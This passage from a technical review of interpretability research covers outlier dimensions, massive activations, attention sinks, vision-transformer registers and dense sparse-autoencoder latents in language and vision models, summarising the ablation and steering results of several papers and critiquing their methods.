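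They then compared each token's value at the outlier coordinates with how often that token occurs in text similar to BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random coordinates. For coordinate 381, it peaked in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also did the most harm. Coordinate 308 correlated with frequency mainly in the early layers, but disabling it did more harm in the late ones. With both disabled, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words too seldom.

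Frequency is a nuisance when measuring similarity between static word vectors, but in BERT it may be part of a mechanism the model uses. BERT adds special tokens to mark the start and end of its input, and in many of its attention heads most tokens attend to these or to punctuation. Puccetti and colleagues found that disabling the outliers removed this pattern in the layer they examined. They hypothesize that the model then performs badly because it can no longer focus on the special tokens, but leave this for further work.

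To test whether frequency causes outliers, they trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting point on differently prepared text:

- With a separator token after every sentence, the model scored 79.6% on the implication task, and 66.9% without its most damaging outlier.
- With about a tenth as many separators, it scored 79.2%, and 47.4% without its outlier.
- With a separator after every sentence but many common words replaced by random rare ones, it scored 76.8%, and 74.4% without its most damaging outlier.

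Flattening the word frequencies nearly removed the effect, which supports the frequency explanation. But it also made the model worse, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could account for part of the change. The run with fewer separators is harder to reconcile with the frequency explanation, because making a very frequent token rarer left an outlier that did more damage when removed. They suggest that the model relied more heavily on its single outlier. Each condition had only one run, so the result could also be due to chance.

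Outliers also appear in a vision transformer, where disabling two coordinates lowered accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. Word frequency cannot explain these outliers, because image patches do not come from a fixed vocabulary.

### One coordinate as a classifier

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, asked how much a single outlier can reveal about the correct answer. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks, then took the coordinate with the highest variance across sentence vectors. Their classifier labels a sentence 1 if its value at this coordinate exceeds

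μ + ε

and 0 otherwise, or the reverse if that works better. Here μ is the coordinate's mean, and they chose ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5 to maximise accuracy on training examples.

| Model | Full model, average accuracy | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% |
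| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

GPT-2's single coordinate scored 91.69% on sentiment, compared with 91.77% for the whole model. BERT's top outlier did much worse, but its fifth-largest nearly matched the full model at judging whether a passage answers a question. The search used steps of 0.5, which may have put BERT at a slight disadvantage because its top outlier has a standard deviation of about 2.2, compared with about 59 for GPT-2's.

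Rudman and colleagues also found that coordinates with higher variance made better classifiers. This could be a consequence of fine-tuning rather than a special property of outliers. Suppose two equally common classes have averages of +m and −m along a coordinate, with variance s² within each class. The total variance is m² + s², so training that pushes the classes apart increases both the variance and the accuracy of a threshold. But many of the outliers existed before fine-tuning. GPT-2's three largest were the same before and after, so fine-tuning seems to encode the label in coordinates that were already large.

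The threshold classifier is a very simple probe. It shows that the label can be read from one coordinate. This makes it plausible that the model's own classifier uses that coordinate, but Rudman and colleagues did not test this by removing the coordinate.

### Do the studies conflict?

The two studies mostly measure different things, because Timkey and van Schijndel changed one late layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues changed all layers. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's outliers in the final layer alone, it did not disrupt the model, and disabling them in the last two layers raised the loss only from 2.30 to 2.67. Disabling them in the first layer alone also did little, probably because the bias in the next layer's LayerNorm restores the large value. A test on a single layer can therefore miss a coordinate that the model depends on across layers.

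Comparing shares is also a demanding test. One coordinate in XLNet's layer 11 contributes 99.6% of the cosine similarity, so it would need to account for 99.6% of the influence on predictions to match. Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing an outlier often changes the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate. An outlier can influence predictions more than any other coordinate and still have a much smaller share of the influence than of the similarity.

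The results also depend on the model. Disabling one outlier in every layer of a 770-million-parameter GPT-2 raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, although disabling six multiplied its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300. Rudman and colleagues found the clearest label information in GPT-2, but only after fine-tuning. A pretrained model can work nearly as well without a coordinate that, after fine-tuning, holds almost all the information needed for a new task.

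Timkey and van Schijndel's view that outliers account for only a small part of a model's abilities still conflicts with the damage to BERT across so many tasks. Their finding about cosine similarity is unaffected, because a coordinate can distort similarity scores whether or not the model depends on it. Standardising a copy of the activations corrects the scores without changing the model.

### Outlier dimensions as units for steering

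Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, went further and treated large coordinates in newer models as interpretable units, each with its own meaning. They worked with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and treated each subject as a domain. For each one, they used 50 questions to choose coordinates and another 50 for evaluation. The score of coordinate j is

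sⱼ = average over layers and questions of | average over tokens of hⱼ |,

where hⱼ is the coordinate's value. They kept the 100 highest-scoring coordinates in each subject, out of 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B, their main model.

To check whether size predicts importance, they set each coordinate to zero in every layer and measured accuracy. On average, the 100 selected coordinates included 89% of the ten or so most damaging ones. Zeroing the highest-scoring coordinate lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by 11.4 points. In Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, zeroing the second-highest lowered average accuracy from 73.3% to 23.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. So the extreme fragility that Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT also occurs in a much newer model.

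When zeroing coordinates reduces a model to guessing, it does not appear to have lost only one subject. Roh and colleagues tested whether the damage was subject-specific by zeroing coordinates of equal rank from a randomly chosen other subject. Zeroing the subject's own coordinate lowered the score by 3.4 points at both rank 5 and rank 10, while zeroing the other subject's lowered it by 1.9 and 1.8 points. This is decent evidence of some specialisation, but the published comparison starts at rank 3 and so omits the most damaging coordinates. Those are largely shared between subjects, with eight of the top ten the same for high-school biology and high-school mathematics.

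The interpretations of individual coordinates vary in quality. The one for coordinate 2106 is fairly convincing, because the coordinate has high values on "ATP", "phosphorylation" and "glycerol" in biology questions. Coordinate 334, which Roh and colleagues describe as a marker of the topic, has a value of 147 on "biology" in a question about lipids, but also 121 on "the" and 116 on a question mark. Its value of about 2,044 on the marker that opens the text is an example of the extreme values confined to a few token positions. Roh and colleagues describe coordinate 1046 as a detector of numbers and symbols, but in a question about a triangle its values are mostly negative, never exceed 0.4, and are closest to zero on the numbers.

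Roh and colleagues also counted which kinds of token had the highest values. On biology questions, 73% of coordinate 2106's top tokens were biological terms. But a language model assigned the categories and was told to prefer subject-specific ones, which probably inflates such figures.

For steering, they took the difference of means v between questions the model got right and those it got wrong, but added it only at the selected coordinates:

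h′ = h + α(m ⊙ v),

where α is the strength and the mask m is 1 at the selected coordinates and 0 elsewhere, so that m ⊙ v keeps only those entries of v. This raised Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy by 3.09 points, against 1.51 for adding the whole vector. It did better in 34 subjects, worse in five and equally well in 18.

Most of that advantage comes from tuning. For each subject, Roh and colleagues picked the best setting using the same 50 questions they evaluated on. They tried ten strengths for whole-vector steering, but for the selective method they tried each strength with five numbers of coordinates, which made 50 settings. With the number of coordinates fixed in advance, the selective method gained between 1.47 points (with 100 coordinates) and 2.07 points (with 500). The larger gain is 0.56 points more than that of whole-vector steering, or about 16 questions out of 2,850.

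Four other models gained 0.95 to 1.93 points more from selective steering, but Roh and colleagues published no comparison at a fixed number of coordinates for them. The subject experiments also lack a control that steers randomly chosen coordinates. The only such control was in a separate experiment on refusals, where the selected coordinates had a much larger effect than random ones.

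## Massive activations and attention sinks

Many language models produce extreme values like the one Roh and colleagues' coordinate 334 had on the opening marker. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found such values and named them massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely define a massive activation as a value with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer.

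In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation in a middle layer was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. The massive activations appeared only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they appeared only at the first token, in two coordinates. Mixtral-8x7B also had them on words such as "and" and "of".

An outlier dimension can be large on most tokens, whereas a massive activation occurs on very few. Sun, Chen and colleagues searched the two LLaMA2 models for coordinates that were large on at least 6% of tokens. They found 10 in one model and 25 in the other, and none of these held massive activations. Massive activations are still linked to the outliers in BERT, because one of the two coordinates that hold them in LLaMA2-13B also has an outlying LayerNorm weight, the kind of parameter Kovaleva and colleagues looked for. Zeroing that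 weight ruins the model.

### How the values arise

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. In these models, each attention or feed-forward module receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. For an activation h with d coordinates, the normalisation is

norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖.

The process starts in the early attention modules. The first token can attend only to itself, so each module applies the same linear map to it in every text. This turns its activation towards a particular direction s. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Most of the exceptions were rare characters that had received little training. Full stops and line breaks attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, so the modules apply nearly the same map to them wherever they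 occur.

An early feed-forward module then amplifies whatever points along s. These modules multiply two linear functions of their input, and for the tokens in question the output at an affected coordinate is approximately

λ(s · h̃)²,

where h̃ is the normalised input and λ is a constant. Only a few coordinates have a very large λ, and they all have nearly the same s. They therefore spike together and in nearly fixed ratios. In LLaMA2-7B this happens in the feed-forward module of layer 2, and in LLaMA2-13B in that of layer 4. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single input coordinate controls the outcome, and that its position is fixed for each model. This would fit the earlier account if s lies mostly along that coordinate.

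Later modules add values typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activations persist through the middle of the network. Near the end, one or a few modules add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which cancels them.

In between, normalisation shrinks all the other values in these tokens almost to zero. Suppose a first token has values of 2,600 and 1,500 in two of its 4,096 coordinates and 0.2 in all the others. Its length is about 3,000, so normalisation turns these values into about 55, 32 and 0.004. An ordinary token with 0.2 in every coordinate would have 1 in every coordinate after normalisation. Since the ratio between the large values is the same from token to token, the next module receives almost the same vector whatever the word was.

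### Why attention goes to these tokens

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's normalised activation. It scores a token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by their total to get weights. The head's output for that token is the weighted sum of the values. Because the weights must add up to 1, the head has to distribute them among the tokens even when none is relevant.

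A token with a nearly constant key can take the surplus attention, keeping the head nearly idle until another token matches the query. Suppose 100 ordinary tokens all score 0 for some query and the first token scores 7. The first token then receives e⁷/(e⁷ + 100), or 92% of the attention. If one ordinary token matches the query and scores 9, it receives 87%, and the first token's share falls to 12%.

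Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sinks form in heads where the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to one another's keys. Other heads distribute attention according to meaning.

Sun, Chen and colleagues split LLaMA2-7B's attention output into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly the same at every token and similar across texts, so it works like a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input.

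The attention to special tokens and punctuation that Puccetti and colleagues observed in BERT may be the same arrangement.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

To test whether the models need these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run normally. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

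| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations per text, and setting them to zero made the model useless. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized activations had no effect.

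The zero-ablation result shows that the model needs a large value at these positions. Without it, normalisation would no longer suppress the token's other coordinates, and the heads would lose the constant key. The mean-ablation result shows that the value does not have to come from the current text. It varied little between texts anyway. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. Anyone who ran only the zero ablation could easily mistake this vital constant for information about the input.

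Replacing the values with their means preserves their locations. In LLaMA2-7B, one pair still occurs at the first full stop or line break, whose position depends on the text. The experiment shows that performance on these benchmarks does not depend on the values' exact sizes, but it does not test whether performance depends on their locations.

Kovaleva and colleagues and Roh and colleagues ablated outlier dimensions, but neither group compared this with replacing the values by their mean. Some of the damage they found may therefore come from removing a constant.

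### From a few tokens to one dominant component

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one sufficiently long activation forces a single direction to dominate. Let x₀ be the first token's activation and M its squared length. Let R be the sum of the squared lengths of all the other activations in the text. The squared components of all activations along the direction of x₀ add up to

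M + αR,

where α is the average squared cosine between x₀ and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The top direction is the one for which this sum is largest, so its sum must be at least M + αR. The total over all directions is M + R. With c = M/R, the top direction's share is therefore at least

(c + α)/(c + 1).

If a text has 1,000 ordinary tokens of length 1 and a first token of length 100, then M is 10,000, R is 1,000 and c is 10. Even if the other tokens are all perpendicular to the first (α = 0), one direction holds at least 10/11, or 91%, of the total. With 10,000 ordinary tokens, c falls to 1 and the guaranteed share to 50%. In Pythia-410M, a small open research model, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the bound nearly equals the measured share in the middle layers, where the massive activations are present.

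The theorem concerns raw activations from one text, whereas PCA first subtracts a mean. That makes little difference if the large value is rare. If a fraction f of tokens have a component of length S along some direction and the rest have none, the variance along it is f(1 − f)S². In the example with 1,000 ordinary tokens, f is 1/1,001 and S is 100, so this variance is about 10. The ordinary tokens contribute about 1 in all other directions together, so the large value's direction still accounts for 91% of the total variance. If every token had the same large component, f would be 1 and the variance along that direction would be zero, because subtracting the mean would remove the component entirely.

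The resulting PC1 mainly separates tokens with massive activations from all the others. Delisle and Tan attribute the dominant component in their ten models to massive activations. A later section covers that component's effects on sparse autoencoders.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the link by intervention. In LLaMA3-8B, they deleted what the first layer's feed-forward module adds to the first token, which kept that token's vector at most twice as long as the others. They measured concentration by the entropy −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of direction j, so the entropy is near zero when one direction's share is close to 1. The entropy normally drops to 0.02, but with the deletion it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5. The first token, normally an attention sink in 85% to 100% of heads, was no longer a sink in any of them.

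The evidence is weaker for sinks than for concentration. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy but only at 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads. In some models, the sinks persisted even after the deletion removed the dominant direction.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the drop in entropy as compression, and propose that the middle layers keep high-level context and discard redundant detail. The theorem does not support that proposal, because one very long vector is enough to lower the entropy even if the other tokens' activations do not change. Their classifiers did work best on activations from 25% to 75% of the way through the network, which shows that plenty of information about the text survives alongside the dominant direction.

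The pattern also appears outside language models. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same jump in length and concentration at layer 11 of Evo, a genomic model, and recommends taking activations from layer 10, just before the jump.

### Signals that the output layer barely reads

A direction can account for most of the variance and still have almost no direct effect on the predicted word. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), Cancedda sorted the directions of LLaMA2's residual stream by how strongly the output layer responds to them. The direction with the strongest response largely tracks word frequency, much like the direction u in the earlier calculation with ln p(w). Cancedda called the 5% with the weakest response dark, which is 256 of the 5,120 directions in LLaMA2-13B.

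The massive activations in LLaMA2-13B originate in the feed-forward module of the fourth layer, which adds a very long vector to the first token. This vector lies almost entirely in the dark directions. When Cancedda filtered the module's output, the loss stayed high until the filter let the last 5% of directions through, so the dark directions hold more than noise.

In a further experiment, filtering the dark directions from the first token alone was enough to cause the damage. Cancedda then left the first token intact and, in every other token, replaced the part that filtering would remove with the same part from a different text. This time the dark directions made no special difference, so their main function seems to be maintaining the attention sink.

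With the sink preserved, filtering out 25% of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. When filters disrupted the sink, the model often produced repetitive text. Cancedda attributes this to heads without a sink copying too much from earlier tokens, which fits the repetition but remains untested.

A common interpretability method, the logit lens, applies the output layer to activations from the middle of the network to see which words they make more likely. It barely detects the dark directions. The largest signal in the model would look irrelevant under this method, because it affects the output through attention in later layers rather than directly.

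One direction may not account for every sink. Cancedda found other heavily attended tokens whose activations also had large dark components but were nearly orthogonal to the first token's activation. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) presents evidence that some models have secondary sinks that differ fundamentally from first-token sinks. The effect of these secondary sinks on the generated text is still unknown.

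### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers treat each image patch as a token, and most add a class token whose final activation represents the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied DINOv2, a Meta model trained on images without labels. In its largest version, 2.37% of patches had activations with a norm above 150, while most had norms below 100. The high-norm activations appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly in uniform background areas where a patch closely resembles its neighbours.

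These patches had lost much of their local information. A linear probe identified an ordinary patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm patch's only 22.8% of the time. A probe for the class of the whole image was more accurate on high-norm patches than on ordinary ones. The table shows its accuracy when it received only one token from each image.

| Token | ImageNet (everyday objects) | Aircraft types | Car models |
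|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| High-norm patch | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% |
| Class token | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% |

Darcet and colleagues inferred that the model reuses uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image. They retrained models with a few extra learnable tokens, called registers, which the models discard at the output. The high-norm patches disappeared. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score for labelling each part of a scene rose from 46.6 to 47.9. Its largest gain was in finding objects without using labels, where its score on one benchmark rose from 35.3 to 55.4. OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, got slightly worse at that task, falling from 38.8 to 37.1.

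Sun, Chen and colleagues disputed the storage explanation. In DINOv2 models trained with registers, they replaced every register activation, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. The registers then held no information about the current image, yet ImageNet accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest model and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. They concluded that registers are learned biases, like the massive activations in language models. In CLIP, a related model without registers, accuracy dropped significantly when they set the two largest massive activations to zero, but barely changed when they set them to their means.

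The probe and ablation results are compatible. The high-norm tokens contain information about the image, but the model does not need that information to classify ImageNet pictures, perhaps because the class token already has it. The ablation tested only classification, so registers may still store information for other tasks.

Retraining is unnecessary. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that fewer than ten neurons in OpenCLIP's sixth layer had consistently large activations on the high-norm patches. They added one blank token to the input, gave it each of these neurons' highest activation, and set the neurons to zero on all other tokens. The high norm moved to the blank token, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero on every token instead lowered accuracy by about 20%.

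In a DINOv2 model, the added register raised the scene-labelling score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same score as with trained registers. The register also took over the image information. A probe on it reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a probe on the original high-norm patches, while a probe on a patch from the centre of the image reached 73.3%. The signal is thus necessary, but it does not have to be on an image patch, where it displaces local content.

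The two kinds of sink are linked in models that process both text and images. *Mind the Spike* (2026) took the image token that would later spike and blocked its attention to the text token with massive activations. This suppressed the image token's spike in 75% to 100% of images.

### Are massive activations artifacts?

Massive activations can cause practical problems. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and turned into infinities. If massive activations are by-products of a design choice, developers could avoid them by choosing a different design.

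Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the training setup at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are across the model's heads.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each module's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
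| Each coordinate squashed separately instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No training loss for the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Bounding the module outputs removed most of the spike but left the sinks and slightly improved perplexity, so massive activations are not necessary for sinks. A model trained without spikes can form sinks in another way. Deleting the spike in LLaMA3-8B also deleted the sinks, but that model had already learned to build its sinks from spikes.

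Sinks nearly vanish when each head has an explicit gate, which supports the idea that sinks exist to turn heads off. They also become much rarer when the model never has to predict words from a short context. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks help certain heads focus on nearby words by keeping attention away from distant ones. But in the experiment without short-context prediction, the largest activation was ten times its normal size while sinks were rare, which fits poorly with their view that models form spikes mainly to influence queries and keys.

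Explicit biases can also replace massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave every head in a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that did not belong to any token. The model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations. OpenAI's GPT OSS models have a learned sink score in each head but no matching value. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations in them. They suspect the missing value is the reason, since the heads have no other way to add a constant.

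Models trained without massive activations perform just as well, which is strong evidence that the architecture does not need them and that they are artifacts in that sense. However, a model already trained with them collapses when they are set to zero. A researcher studying such a model can usually project the resulting component out of a copy of the activations and lose little beyond information about which tokens are sinks. Removing the component from the running model would disrupt attention in nearly every later layer, unless the constant it supplies were restored.

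## Frequently active features in sparse autoencoders

An SAE reconstructs each activation from only a few latents, so most latents should be inactive on most tokens. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge should be zero in nearly all text. But SAEs also learn dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on about half. As with other dominant directions, researchers must decide whether to treat them as noise or find out what they represent.

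Each latent has two directions. The encoder direction eᵢ determines when latent i is active, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what it adds to the rebuilt activation x̂:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over all latents i.

Here cᵢ and b are learned constants, and σ sets low values to zero, so fᵢ is never negative. In a JumpReLU SAE, σ zeroes every value below a threshold learned separately for each latent. A TopK SAE keeps only the K highest values for each token.

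### Why dense latents looked like artifacts

Dense latents are hard to describe. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) treats latents that respond to many, possibly unrelated, patterns as uninformative. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson recall that their team often assumed such activations were noise.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the same few latents kept recurring among the densest, or most frequently active, in several SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. One, active on about 40% of tokens, grew stronger later in the text, and another, active on about 35%, grew weaker. A third, active on about 30%, had a nearly constant value at the first token, but its other activations looked random. The ten densest latents often included two with nearly opposite decoder directions, and the less frequently active one always seemed uninterpretable.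 The researchers guessed that these pairs were "symptoms of optimization failure", with one latent cancelling spurious activations of the other.

The usual training objective also does not prevent dense latents. Developers commonly train JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on L0, the number of latents active on a token. If pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, the average L0 is Σ pᵢ. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents and an average L0 of 10. Every latent could be active on 1% of tokens, or ten could be active on 50% each and the other 990 on about 0.5%. The penalty is the same in both cases, so training can produce dense latents whenever they reduce the reconstruction error.

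### Penalising frequency

Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, proposed adding a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to constants, their penalty has the form

Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀),

where p₀ is the frequency above which the second term outweighs the first. With p₀ = 0.1, the 1,000 latents in the example would cost 11 if all were active on 1% of tokens, but about 35 if ten were active on half.

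The three Google DeepMind researchers trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The new penalty removed most dense latents and only slightly worsened reconstruction at a given L0.

To measure interpretability, they had a language model write a description of each latent and then use it to predict how active the latent would be on other texts. The unweighted average score showed no clear pattern, but when they weighted each latent by how often it was active, the new SAEs tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU ones. The weighting matters because an SAE could get an excellent unweighted average by devoting most of its latents to specific two-word sequences, which are easy to describe, and reconstructing everything else with a few uninterpretable dense latents.

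Rajamanoharan and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty was an improvement. It might split an uninterpretable dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable, and the dense latents might be meaningful. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that the dense latents could be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens. Splitting them would then make the SAE less faithful to the model, even if its interpretability scores rose. The team replied that this was plausible.

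### The retraining test

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. It uses the final layer (layer 25) of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from the same family.

1. Train an SAE and find the latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens.
2. Project the subspace spanned by those latents out of every activation.
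3. Train a new SAE from scratch on the result.
4. As a control, repeat steps 2 and 3 with an equally large set of non-dense latents.

The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while dense latents remained common after the control removal. This held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If the training procedure produced dense latents whatever the data, the new SAE would have learned another set along other directions. Longer training did not remove dense latents, and their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

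An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reported that SAEs with different random starting points learn different dense latents that span the same subspace. This also suggests that the subspace is a property of the activations rather than of how the SAE was trained.

### Antipodal pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score,

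sᵢ = max cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ), taken over all other latents j.

If the encoder and decoder cosines are both −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two near-identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers found scores near 1 only for pairs pointing in opposite directions. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Antipodality rose with density in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

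The pairs probably arise because latents cannot be negative. Suppose the component of the activations along a direction u is positive on some tokens and negative on others. A latent with decoder direction u can reconstruct only the positive values, so the SAE needs a second latent, with direction −u, for the negative ones. In the earlier two-number example, where activations are (10a, b), one such pair would reconstruct 10a, and each latent would be active on half of all inputs.

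This account fits better than the guess about optimisation failure. One latent can cancel another only if both are active on the same token, and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that paired latents are never active together.

The antipodal pairs seem to result from reconstructing activations, and dense features in other tools need not form them. Chen and Batson examined a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of feed-forward modules. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest of its 30 million features, including commas, line breaks and possible ends of clauses. None of the ten formed antipodal pairs, and the two with the most complementary meanings had a cosine similarity of only −0.14.

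### Six classes of dense latent

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B into six classes, with an automated test for each. The last column lists any evidence they offer that the model uses latents of that class.

| Class | Test | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, positive or negative, with distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | None |
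| Context binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction | Steering |
| Near-nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten directions that the output layer reads least | Ablation, for some latents |
| First letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Output weights |
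| Parts of speech | The token's part of speech predicts whether the latent is active, with a score (AUC) above 0.75 | None |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with PC1 | None |

For the position test, the researchers measured how far each activation extended along a latent's decoder direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They compared this with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Paragraph latents did not respond to artificially inserted line breaks, so they seem to track real paragraphs. The researchers argue that position is always relevant to prediction, since a model needs information about how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop. That would explain why the signal is always present, but they did not test this by removing the signal.

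First-letter latents relate to the first letter of the next token, not the current one. One latent in layer 25 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. In that layer, 114 latents passed the test. Of these, 21 were dense, making up about a fifth of the layer's dense latents. The test uses only the model's weights, which are a fairly good guide to a latent's direct effect on the prediction because only normalisation and the output layer come after layer 25.

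The evidence for the part-of-speech class is weaker. Individual categories such as verbs predicted the latents' activity poorly, so the researchers merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a group of "meaningful words". This raised the AUC to about 0.8 for many latents in early layers. The AUC here is the average of two rates: how often the token is a meaningful word when the latent is active, and how often it is not when the latent is inactive. An AUC of 0.8 leaves much unexplained, and it is easier to reach if the grouping is chosen after narrower ones fail.

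The principal-component class describes a latent's direction, not what it represents. One antipodal pair consistently reconstructs most of PC1, but the other dense latents lie mostly outside the top five components, so dense latents do not simply copy PCA's leading directions. The PC1 pair fits none of the other classes and has no clear interpretation. It remained when the dictionary size or average L0 was changed.

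### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active over long runs of tokens, and their apparent meaning varies between texts. In one text, two paired latents in layer 12 seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, they seemed to track healthcare and a press conference.

To test whether such a pair influences the model, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B passages of at least 400 tokens and recorded the phrases on which each latent was active. The model continued each passage normally, then once more for each latent, with the pair's subspace projected out and that latent's direction added at twice its earlier activation in the passage. Another language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation was closer to, with "unclear" as a third option. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the judgements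 that differed from the one for the normal continuation had changed in the intended direction.

The results depended on where the comparison phrases came from. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when the phrases came from the same passage, and 53% to 80% when they came from other passages.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these directions work like slots that the model fills with whatever concepts matter in the current text. They acknowledge that the directions might instead represent some general property that is hard to put into words. The comparison cannot easily distinguish these explanations because, under either one, a continuation about a casino will resemble few phrases from other passages. Running the same comparison on sparse latents with a fixed meaning would have helped, since those should remain recognisable across passages.

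Either way, steering along these directions at twice the usual strength changes what the model writes about. If the slot explanation is right, a researcher who looks for one meaning across many texts could easily mistake such a direction for noise.

### Latents that regulate confidence

The near-nullspace of the output layer, like Cancedda's dark directions, consists of directions that hardly affect any word's score. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents passed the near-nullspace test, but three quarters of those were dense, and these dense ones made up 40% of the layer's dense latents. The cutoff is fairly loose, since a latent can pass with only about 4% of its squared length in the ten near-nullspace directions, though a random direction would have only about 0.4%.

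A direction that has almost no weight in the output layer can still change the model's confidence through the final normalisation, which divides the activation by its length. We can measure confidence by the entropy of the prediction, −Σ P(w) ln P(w), which is low when one word has nearly all the probability.

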